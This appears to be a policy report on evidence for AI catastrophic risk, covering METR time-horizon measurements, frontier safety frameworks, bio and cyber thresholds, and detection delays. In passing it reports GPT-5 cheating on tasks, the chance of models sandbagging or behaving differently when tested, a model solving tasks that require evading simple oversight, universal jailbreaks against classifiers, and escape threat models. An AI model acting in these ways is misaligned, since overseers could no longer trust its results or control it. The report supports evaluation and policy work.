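A more philosophical objection to relying on the quiet record is that people can observe only histories in which they survived. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) illustrates this with a supervolcano. Suppose it had a 50% chance of erupting in the past, and humanity had a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Among the histories that still contain people, only about 9% include an eruption. Anyone who took 9% for the true risk would understate it by a factor of 5.5. If no one could survive an eruption, people would never find one in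 their past, however likely it had been.

The size of this bias depends on how many of the disasters kill everyone. If people are certain to survive an eruption, the same calculation gives the correct 50%. An AI-assisted attack that killed 10,000 people would leave billions to report it, and so would the failure of a national power grid. Observation selection therefore gives officials no reason to discount years without catastrophes like these. It could matter only for human extinction or something close to it.

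Even for catastrophes that would leave no observers, philosophers disagree about whether survival biases estimates of how often they occur. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that survivors tend to see fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest. But survival is more likely if eruptions are rare, so our survival is evidence of a low rate, and Thomas argues that the two effects cancel out. He compares the case to a man who tosses a coin many times to find out whether it is fair, while his dog sometimes barks at heads. If the dog happens to stay silent, the man learns nothing more about the coin from the silence once he has counted the heads, and he can trust the frequency he observed. A fatal eruption corresponds to a bark, except that it would have left no observer. Thomas holds that this difference should not change the estimate.

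The dispute over how far survival counts as evidence mattered little for AI policy in 2026. Even if survival counts in full, three years of it rule out only an extinction rate above about one a year, and no one was proposing a rate that high.

### The best case for the quiet record

The record is still useful evidence. Hundreds of millions of people were using AI systems every week, and some of them must have wanted to do serious harm. If 100 people a year (another invented number) made a determined attempt to kill on a large scale with AI's help, three years without a catastrophe would put a ceiling of about 1% on the chance that any one attempt succeeds. If the chatbots of 2023 to 2025 could have enabled any angry amateur to commit mass murder, people would almost certainly have found out. Officials could reasonably rule out that possibility for the models already in use. The argument is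 weaker if very few people were trying, because the same record then puts a much looser limit on each attempt's chance of success.

Counting users does not lower the ceiling on the risk to society as a whole, however. At 700 million users a week, a year without a catastrophe contains about 36 billion weeks of individual use, so the rule of three limits the risk to about 1 in 12 billion for each of those weeks. But next year will bring at least another 36 billion, and multiplying the two figures gives a ceiling of three catastrophes for the year. The rule gives the same ceiling after one year without a catastrophe when the number of users is ignored.

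Years without a catastrophe also limit what people who expect disaster can claim. They might say that the dangerous models are too new, that nobody has tried to cause a catastrophe yet, or that safeguards worked. Each explanation may be reasonable on its own, but if they always offer another one, events can no longer contradict their claim. A theory that makes such years almost certain gains no support when they occur, so its support has to come from other evidence.

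Forecasts of rapidly rising risk are easy to test if the forecaster states a starting level. Suppose someone had said at the end of 2022 that the cumulative risk so far was 0.1 expected catastrophes and would double every six months. This implies 6.3 catastrophes over the following three years, and less than a 1 in 500 chance of none. None had occurred by the end of 2025, so that forecast failed. A forecaster who started from 0.001 with the same doubling time would have expected only 0.063 catastrophes over those three years, which is consistent with none occurring. But this second forecast implies only a 38% chance of no catastrophe in 2026 and 2027 combined, so it too would fail within a few more years if none occurred.

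## Measurements of how long a task AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has measured how fast their abilities are growing. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the work. METR's chart of these estimates became one of the best-known leading indicators in the AI debate. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal".

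### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the file of commands from a list of four file names. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, ideally by a factor of 30.

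Skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average first made timed attempts at most of the tasks. Their more than 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people finish in 40 and 90 minutes and a third gives up, the length is √(40 × 90) = 60 minutes. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.

Each AI model then tried every task about eight times, using software that let it run commands and use tools. The researchers scored each attempt automatically as a success or a failure, and fitted a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task:

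*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Here *t* is the task's length in human time, and the fitting finds the values of *h* and *β* that best match the results. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The other number, *β*, determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. (Statisticians call this a logistic curve in the logarithm of *t*.)

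Suppose a model succeeds in 8 out of 10 attempts at 15-minute tasks, 5 out of 10 at one-hour tasks and 2 out of 10 at four-hour tasks. A curve with *h* = 60 minutes and *β* = 1 passes through all three points, so the model's 50% time horizon is one hour. On the same curve, the model's predicted chance of completing a two-hour task is one in three.

A one-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the model works on it. When AI systems succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a model with a one-hour horizon does not have an even chance at every one-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results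 on the rest.

### From one hour to 27

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. By early 2025 the best models had reached about an hour, and Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months in between.

In January 2026, METR revised its estimates using 228 tasks, including 31 that take people at least eight hours, up from 14. The first four rows below come from that revision, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Cotra, a METR researcher.

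| Model and release date | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

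The revision made recent progress look faster. Estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose, which cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks this happened because the new tasks had a slightly different mix of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 was still about seven months.

In March METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to its measurements and warned that those above 16 hours were unreliable, because the tasks were nearly too easy for the models.

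METR therefore built harder tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, compared with a little over threefold if horizons double every seven months.

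### Why half an hour and five hours were both correct

In February 2026, METR's estimates gave the best models horizons of several hours, while the *International AI Safety Report* described AI as reliably completing tasks that take a person about half an hour. The figures differ because METR's is the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. Kwa and colleagues also calculated the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, and found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on its release but an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts.

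In the invented example above, the 80% horizon is 15 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon. Longer tasks give a model more chances to go wrong. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores the idea that a model has the same small chance of failing in each minute's worth of human work. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, and its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The measured gap is larger, probably because tasks of the same length vary so much in how hard they are for a model, which fails some short ones every time.

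The relevant success rate depends on the harm. Five independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, give a 97% chance of at least one success, so a criminal who can check the result and start again might not need a reliable AI. But repetition would not have helped with the one-third of tasks that GPT-5 failed every time, and a failed break-in may alert the victim. METR cannot offer a useful figure for harms that require high reliability, because measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

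The lower figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because Kwa and colleagues found that both horizons were growing at almost the same rate. The fivefold gap between them is about 2.3 doublings. At one doubling every seven months, models would take about 16 months to become reliable at tasks they now complete half the time. At one every 3.6 months, they would take about eight.

### What the tasks leave out

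The most common objection is that software is a special case. METR replies that it found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels, and that it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also gives a reason for caution about the speed of progress, because the acceleration it found was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can easily train models by rewarding correct ones. METR's figures are therefore much better evidence about hacking than about biological weapons.

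Even within software, METR's tasks are unusually tidy. Each comes with clear instructions and an automatic test of success, while real work often involves other people, changing circumstances and goals that no program can score. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But performance had improved at a similar pace on tidier and messier tasks. METR later found that success rates dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test.

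The November 2026 update included work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, Naam's horizons for the companies' models were 33 times as long as OpenAI observed in real work and 41 times as long as Google observed. These multiples are probably too high. Naam converted scores from a broader index of AI ability instead of using METR's measurements, and the conversion gives the best model of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. METR reported about that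 length in November for a 50% success rate, which by the usual ratio implies an 80% horizon of around five hours. Correcting for a fivefold exaggeration would still leave a gap of six to eight times, so officials should not take 27 hours as the length of task that AI can complete in an ordinary office.

### How precise the numbers are

Long tasks are scarce because they are expensive. Timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of work and probably cost more than a million dollars, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. In the January 2026 revision, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. That is a large part of why the range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

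METR's human timings come from testers who start each task without background knowledge, as a new employee or freelancer would. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The models' results fitted the contractors' times. A task that METR counts as 27 hours might therefore take only a few hours for someone who knows the project well.

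METR's main defence is that the growth rate is more trustworthy than any single horizon. If the tasks are too easy, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the doubling time hardly changes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), supports this. It accounted for uncertainty in the human timings, including failed attempts. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%.

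An error in the level of the measured time horizons matters less for policy than one might expect. If every horizon were ten times too long, the true trend would reach any given length 3.3 doublings later, a delay of 23 months if horizons double every seven months and 12 months at the November 2026 rate.

An error that grows or shrinks with the length of the task would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would distort the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI models than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models' time horizons rose through the easier range between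 2023 and early 2025, so some of the growth in those years was less impressive than it looked. This does not apply to the growth since.

### What an official could have extrapolated in mid-2025

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time for the length of task AI can complete at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that models would reach eight hours by August 2025, when the post was written. They had reached 2 hours 17 minutes, so the most aggressive expectations had already proved wrong.

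From that starting point, an official who trusted the historical rate would have predicted a horizon of about 4 hours in February 2026 and 11 hours in November. The faster 2025 rate gives about 6 hours and 25 hours. METR later estimated about 12 hours for February and up to 27 for November. The predictions from the historical rate were therefore too low by a factor of between two and three, while those from the 2025 rate were too low in February and nearly right in November.

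Part of the February gap comes from the change in METR's tasks, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 to 3 hours 34 minutes. Extrapolating from that estimate at the 2025 rate gives about 9 hours, well within the error range for Claude Opus 4.6. The November figure is again based on new tasks, so luck partly determines how closely it matches the extrapolation.

People who knew the data well also tended to guess low. In January 2026 Cotra expected the best horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this much too conservative. She noted in the same article that Claude Opus 4.6 had by then solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Another post from early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers were spending a sizeable share of their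 computing power on reinforcement learning, but the November rate showed no slowdown yet.

Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in mid-2029, though they noted that the faster trend since 2024 would bring this forward to 2027 or even late 2026. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes 2.6 doublings, which at 3.6 months per doubling gives a date of about September 2027.

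Such a trend is useful for planning. Suppose an official in August 2025 was designing a rule that would take two years to come into force. At the historical rate, the rule would apply to models with horizons of about 25 hours, and at the 2025 rate, nearly 100 hours. A rule suited to the two-hour models of the day would have been out of date in either case. Public models passed 25 hours in 15 months.

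### From longer tasks to harm

The trend's good record shows that time horizons predict later time horizons, but not whether they predict harm. Kwa and colleagues wrote only that they could not rule out that a model with a one-month horizon would be able to cause catastrophic harm.

A longer horizon leads to a disaster only if several conditions hold. The model must be able to do the harmful task. Someone must have access to it, and either that person must intend harm or the model must act in ways its developer did not want. The target's defences must also be too weak to stop the attempt. METR's measure covers only part of the first condition.

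If the curve in the invented example applied to a computer break-in that would take a skilled hacker 40 hours, a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed in about 2% of attempts, one with a five-hour horizon in 11%, and one with a 27-hour horizon in 40%. The chance of success rises almost in proportion to the horizon at first and then levels off, so the risk would not keep doubling with the horizon, even with everything else fixed. The link between horizon and risk is weaker still for a biological attack, because METR's tasks involve no laboratory work.

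Access to a model depends on its developer. Anthropic restricted Mythos at first, so criminals did not immediately gain the ability indicated by its long time horizon. The horizon also does not indicate whether defenders or attackers will find a flaw first.

METR does not treat the time horizon as a test of a model's behaviour. When it assessed GPT-5 for the risk of a catastrophic loss of control, it also used AI to review the model's reasoning and asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. The review suggested that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, but found many cases of cheating on tasks, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

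A short time horizon is in some ways more informative than a long one, because a model that usually fails at tasks longer than two hours is unlikely to carry out a plan that would take an expert weeks. In August 2025, that was a fair reason to doubt that public models could escape human control and stay free. By May 2026, METR could no longer measure the best models reliably, so officials had lost much of that reassurance, even though no time-horizon test had shown that a model was dangerous.

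## Dangerous-capability tests and the thresholds crossed in 2025

A time horizon measures general skill at computer work. Developers also run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as guiding a novice through a plan to make a biological weapon. Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced extra safeguards for a new model because of such tests, though none of the companies had concluded that its model had crossed the threshold for dangerous capability.

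### How a frontier safety framework works

A developer uses a frontier safety framework to decide what it will do about bad test results before it sees them. The developer starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause severe harm and how an AI model could help them. From that it works out a capability threshold, chooses tests that show how close a model is to the threshold, and lists the safeguards that a model must have once it gets there.

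One threat model in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is that people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, could use an AI model to help them acquire a weapon capable of mass killing. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), acquiring such a weapon takes a long time, requires skill and often fails, so a model would have to help over many conversations. A model reaches the threshold when it can "significantly assist" such people in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic must then protect it under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter standard than its earlier models needed.

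Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the technical report released with the model, distinguishes "rule-out" from "rule-in" tests. A low score on a rule-out test shows that a model is safely below the threshold, while a high score on a rule-in test shows that the model has crossed it. Anthropic relies mostly on rule-out tests, because rule-in tests are harder to run and usually need trials with human participants. A high score on a rule-out test removes the evidence of safety without proving that the model is dangerous.

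Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* includes a similar margin. A model that reaches an "alert threshold" may be approaching a "critical capability level", so the company studies it more closely. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a "High" level in biology means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe harm.

### Three precautionary decisions

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025, pointed in different directions.

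| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Novices' scores for a weapons plan, with the model relative to without it | Up to 2.8 times is acceptable; 5 times or more adds significant risk | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks, with five attempts allowed | Below 50% rules the threshold out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
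| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above the line, as its predecessor had been |

The planning trial's multiple of 2.53 is below 2.8, but this offers limited reassurance because each group had only eight to ten people. Those without the model scored 25% on average and those with it 63%, each give or take 13 points. At the extremes of both margins, the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to more than 6. Every participant also made at least one critical mistake. Specialists from the consultancy Deloitte, who questioned the model over three days, noted substantially more risk in parts of the process, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers.

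"We have not determined whether the ASL-3 Standard is required for this model," Anthropic wrote in its announcement, adding that it "could not rule out the need" and was acting as a precaution. It installed classifiers, separate AI models that read requests and answers as they occur and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. It also paid outsiders to find "universal jailbreaks", ways of wording requests that reliably defeat such protections. To stop thieves from copying the model, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its systems.

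OpenAI made a similar decision in July about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI found only small improvements over its earlier models. The agent got the highest score so far on questions about faulty laboratory procedures, but still scored below the median expert's 42%. On virology troubleshooting it did no better than older models, which had all beaten the human average. The gain was clearer when SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, asked it ten hard questions that require a thorough search of the scientific literature. The agent answered four, while OpenAI's previous model, o3, had averaged 1.5.

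OpenAI nonetheless decided to treat the agent as High in biology and chemistry. It wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but that it had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". Its earlier models had been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together cross it even if each looked minor. OpenAI used almost the same words about GPT-5 the following month. Fortune (2025) reported that the rating meant the agent "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, although OpenAI had said it lacked definitive evidence of this.

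OpenAI trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests and added two layers of automated checks on all its traffic. The first picked out conversations about biology, and the second checked whether an answer was safe to show. The second caught 84% of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set of examples. Britain's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they exploited before describing the safeguards as sufficient.

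On 1 August, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that tests several lines of reasoning at once, had reached the early-warning level for help with such weapons. The model gave more detailed and sometimes more accurate answers than its predecessors, but it did not consistently get past every difficult step. Fifteen experts, eight of them from the company, estimated how much it would improve an attacker's chances. They thought it gave substantially more help than web searches with parts of the process, which was one of the main reasons for the alert. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the company could not "rule out" that the model had reached the critical level, so it took "a precautionary approach". It blocked dangerous answers, monitored use and prepared to disable abusive accounts.

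Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published that November, said that further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think was below the critical level. Anyone at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 could therefore have known that one of the three warnings had been lifted.

The company had also redefined the level in September. A model had previously reached it by substantially increasing a poorly resourced attacker's ability to cause mass casualties, but now its help must lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale" in particular scenarios. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Deep Think on a set of biology benchmarks, yet it did not even trigger the alert under the new rules. The new definition may well be better, because measuring ability alone can overstate danger, but the change from an alert to no alert does not mean the models had become less capable.

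### What "could not rule out" means

A developer that cannot rule out danger has not shown that its model is safe. This result is more worrying if the same tests usually do rule out danger in harmless models.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is over a threshold. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The tests fail to clear 95% of models that are over it and 30% of models that are not. If the developer cannot clear this one, the probability that it is over the threshold becomes

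(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 26%.

The model is still almost three times as likely to be below the threshold as above it. If the tests failed to clear 90% of harmless models, the probability that the model is above the threshold would rise only to 10.5%, and the announcement would provide almost no evidence. Anthropic's tests had not become that unreliable, since they cleared Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model the company tested at the same time. Novices who used Sonnet 4 in the planning trial scored 1.7 times as high as those without it.

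Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined whether Anthropic's results supported its decision to use the higher standard for Opus 4. The results would not have supported a finding that the model was dangerous, but Anthropic's policy did not require one. Under the policy, Anthropic must use the higher standard whenever it has not yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold.

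That rule makes sense if the safeguards are a small burden compared with the possible harm. Anthropic expected its classifiers to need moderately more computing power and to block some harmless requests, and it could remove them if later tests showed they weren't needed. Waiting for a definite answer would have meant delaying the release or selling the model with weaker protection. Anthropic also noted that such answers take longer to reach as models approach a threshold. It had begun preparing the new protections before it knew whether Opus 4 would need them, partly because it expected to find mistakes in them.

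OpenAI made a similar choice when it rated a model as High without definitive evidence. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends in *Risky Business* that other developers do the same. However, a 26% chance that a model is over a threshold is not a 26% chance of an attack. That chance may justify a filter that a company can switch off, but a ban on the model would need much stronger evidence.

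### What the tests cannot establish

A model that passes a test has shown that it can do at least that much, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't find the right way to use it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. In one set of tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a common type. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. OpenAI calls its own test results a lower bound on what its models can do.

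A test can understate a model's ability and still overstate the risk of an attack, because written tests leave out much of the hands-on laboratory work and an attacker also needs equipment and materials. Anthropic said it was unsure how much practical skill matters compared with knowledge, and that it had to estimate real-world effects with a probabilistic model. The experts who tried ChatGPT agent found mistakes that could set a partly experienced person back by months.

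Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle guard against misuse. Testers only have to be better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities, and developers can give them advantages, such as a version of the model without safeguards. Testers lose those advantages if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it for anyone to download.

Tests become less useful for ruling out dangerous capabilities as models improve. A set of virology questions that experts find difficult could no longer help rule out such capabilities in Opus 4, because its predecessor had already beaten the experts' average. Anthropic also used a programming task to rule out more advanced skills, with a limit of 20% successful attempts. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts, about 33%, and Anthropic stopped treating the task as a valid rule-out test. A low score can also understate a model's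 ability. Opus 4 scored 0.355 on a set of AI research tasks, compared with its predecessor's 0.440, perhaps because Anthropic had tuned the instructions for the older model.

For misuse, a test of ability covers much of what matters about the model, because a human attacker supplies the intention. For loss of control, the model's own tendencies matter just as much as its abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can reliably measure them. Testers can put a model in a situation where it could misbehave unnoticed and see whether it does. Misbehaviour would be an important finding, but good behaviour in one situation does not guarantee it in another.

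A model might also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, or behave better than it otherwise would. Barnett and Thiergart raised this possibility in 2024 without data. By 2025 developers were measuring some of the skills this would require. In Google DeepMind's tests, Deep Think solved three of 11 tasks that require a model to work out and use facts about its own situation, and one of four that require it to evade simple oversight. Gemini 3 Pro got the same scores in November. METR's review similarly suggested that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. These findings were fair evidence that deception had not badly distorted the 2025 results. Such evidence becomes less reassuring as models improve, because a model that could hide its abilities could also fail these tests on purpose.

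### How a warning can arrive late

Frameworks depend on developers noticing milder abilities before dangerous ones appear. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that this will always happen, because the dangerous abilities may follow the milder ones before the next test, or a single improvement in training may produce both at once.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of the delay. They place danger on a single scale. Each part of the scale has a detection rate *r*, which is higher where testers have better tests, and the testers' estimate is the highest level of danger they have detected. Suppose the threshold is at *y*\* and the true level of danger has reached *y*, somewhere above it. The probability that the testers have not yet noticed the crossing is

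*P*(missed) = exp(−∫ from *y*\* to *y* of *r*(*u*) d*u*).

In the illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and danger rises by one unit in each period. With a constant detection rate of 0.5, the chance that testers miss the crossing altogether is *e*^(−0.5 × 5), or about 8%. If they do notice it, they are about 1.5 periods late on average. Quadrupling the detection rate cuts the average delay to 0.5 periods.

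Now suppose the testers have built few tests for dangers above level 6, so the detection rate there falls to 0.1. With the weaker tests, the integral is 0.5 from level 5 to 6 and 0.4 from level 6 to 10, so the chance of missing the crossing rises to *e*^(−0.9), or about 41%. With the stronger tests, it is only about 9%, because they usually detect the crossing before capability passes level 6. If the threshold is well above level 6, the chance of missing it exceeds 80% with either set.

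A capability test can therefore give warning before any harm occurs but after the model has become dangerous. Faster progress makes this worse, since testers have less time to build the next tests. The figures are only illustrative, and Bova and colleagues assume that tests never raise a false alarm. Their calculation leaves out cases like Deep Think's alert, which led to extra safeguards for a model that turned out to be below the critical level. Officials who rely on thresholds should expect some late warnings and some unnecessary ones.

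### Whether developers exaggerate or play down the danger

In all three 2025 cases, the company that stood to profit from the model also set the threshold and judged the results. Such a company might exaggerate the danger, because a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one and because strict rules could burden smaller rivals. The second motive resembles Kratsios's complaint in New Delhi that a focus on safety protects incumbents.

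An AI developer also has reasons to play down danger. Safeguards cost money and annoy customers, and a delay lets competitors get ahead. Bova and colleagues describe how staff facing a deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false alarm and then work to justify the dismissal.

The decisions of 2025 do not fit well with claims that AI companies were playing down the danger or exaggerating it. A company trying to play it down would probably have stressed that Opus 4's result in the planning trial was within the acceptable range, and one trying to boast about how dangerous its model was would probably have used stronger words than "could not rule out". The companies also published results that outsiders could use to argue against their decisions, though Anthropic kept some sensitive biological thresholds and results private.

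Competitive pressure was more obvious in 2026. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. According to Semafor, an executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic began publishing a report on its overall risks every three to six months, which it says goes beyond the capability tests in its system cards. GovAI, a research organisation, judged in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it was better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company would not follow. But GovAI worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and noted that the new reports still rely largely on Anthropic's account of itself.

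Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself as a "voluntary framework" and lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Some revision is sensible when the science is so new, but a government could not count on a company to stop at a threshold the company was free to change. The test results were still useful to officials, who could set their own thresholds.

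### Cyber and research thresholds in 2026

Biology received most of the attention in 2025, but models were also advancing quickly in cybersecurity. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which preceded Deep Think, was the first model to reach Google DeepMind's alert threshold for help with serious cyberattacks. In August 2025, Deep Think solved 4 of the 12 hardest challenges in one of the company's main cyber tests. By November, Gemini 3 Pro could solve 11 of them, so the test was almost no longer useful as evidence that a model was safe. Google DeepMind had by then written a harder set of 13 challenges. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of these from start to finish, and the company concluded that the model was still below the critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro also met the alert threshold without reaching the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

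Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold when it released Opus 4. It preferred to assess cyber abilities continually, and it judged that Opus 4's abilities did not pose a catastrophic risk. Less than a year later, its Mythos model alarmed officials in Washington with its skill at breaking into software. If a legislature had copied Anthropic's thresholds into law in May 2025, the law would have had no threshold for the ability that worried the government most in May 2026.

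Developers also monitor how well models can do AI research, because models that speed up the building of better models could outpace safety testing. In May 2025, none of the four Anthropic researchers who assessed Opus 4 for this ability thought it could fully automate the work of a junior colleague. By late 2026, the company's policy included a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On 2 November, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned in an updated prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that it "may imminently meet" the threshold (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

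Eight days later, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In a system card published the day before, it had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

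The November decision went further than those of 2025, because Anthropic said a threshold had been met, not just that it could not rule this out. The decision also relied on a forecast, which is harder for outsiders to check than a test of a finished model. But a forecast can give more warning, which shortens the delay that Bova and colleagues describe. The announcement worried safety officials, but it could have pleased investors who believed in the company's plans. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original October prospectus as a plan to use AI to build better AI, with the danger played down "quite a lot".

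## Controlled trials of what people can do with AI help

Most capability tests examine a model on its own. The risk of misuse depends on how much better a person performs with the model than without it, which researchers call uplift. A model could answer every exam question about viruses and still provide no uplift if its users can't put the answers into practice or could have found them with a search engine.

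A randomised controlled trial measures uplift directly. Researchers recruit volunteers, randomly choose which of them may use AI, and give everyone the same work. With enough volunteers, the two groups will be about equally talented and experienced, so a clear difference in their results must come from the AI. Such a trial gives more direct evidence about potential harm than a capability test does, though the volunteers don't intend to hurt anyone.

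Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon. Bengio and colleagues note that even a study of AI assistance with weapons could break national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore ask people to write plans, answer questions or do harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills.

### Whether only the added risk should count

Uplift matters to policy because of marginal risk, the risk an AI system adds beyond what existing tools, such as web search, already allow. Casado (2024), in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, argued that American regulators should concentrate on marginal risk and depart from existing rules only once they understand it. Casado, who works for the venture capital firm a16z, pointed out that many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models had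 since been in use for years with little effect on security threats. Casado later made the same case in a podcast, a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*

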